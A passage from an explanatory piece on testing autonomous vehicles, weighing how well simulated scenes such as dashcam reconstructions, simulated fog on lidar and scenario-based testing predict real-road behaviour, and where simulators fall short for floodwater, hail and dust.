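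Scenes reconstructed from real footage keep more of the unusual details of real events than hand-built simulations do. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam videos of American roadworks into simulated scenes. Some of the videos come from Chicago, Indianapolis and Charlotte, which the paper says are missing from existing planning benchmarks. Covering more cities matters because US states and cities add their own rules to national work-zone standards. A hand-built simulator contains only the objects and behaviour that its designers thought to include, and the paper warns that both still differ from reality.

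There is fairly good evidence that training on simulated scenes improves detection on real roads. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds* (2021), Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues added simulated fog to clear-weather lidar recordings and trained detectors on the result, which improved detection in real fog. Mask2Anomaly's training on pasted-in objects also carried over to real images. In both cases the researchers could test on real recordings, but such recordings are missing for floods and hail.

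There is less evidence on whether a whole car behaves on the road as it does in simulation. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-driving car's encounters with a pedestrian, then repeated selected cases with a real car on a test track. The real car behaved unsafely in 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation and in 6.7% of those that were safe. The simulator was therefore useful for finding cases worth testing, but it missed some unsafe behaviour. These were a few chosen cases on a closed track, so the percentages may not hold for other hazards or for public roads.

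Methods still need more testing in real conditions, according to recent reviews. Beigi and Park found that most of the methods they reviewed for critical situations lacked such validation. In *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Viktor and Kiss reviewed 66 studies published between 2014 and 2025 and called for large-scale real-world validation.

How far simulation can replace such tests depends on which part of the driving system fails. A simulator could expose a conflict between two rules, like the one behind the school-bus fault, without realistic images, as long as someone thought to include a waiting bus. It could also test how a vehicle responds when a passing lorry hides an officer, again without realistic images, if someone thought to run that scene. For floodwater, hail or dust, the simulator must first reproduce what the sensors would record, and developers can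 check that only against measurements from real water, ice and dust.
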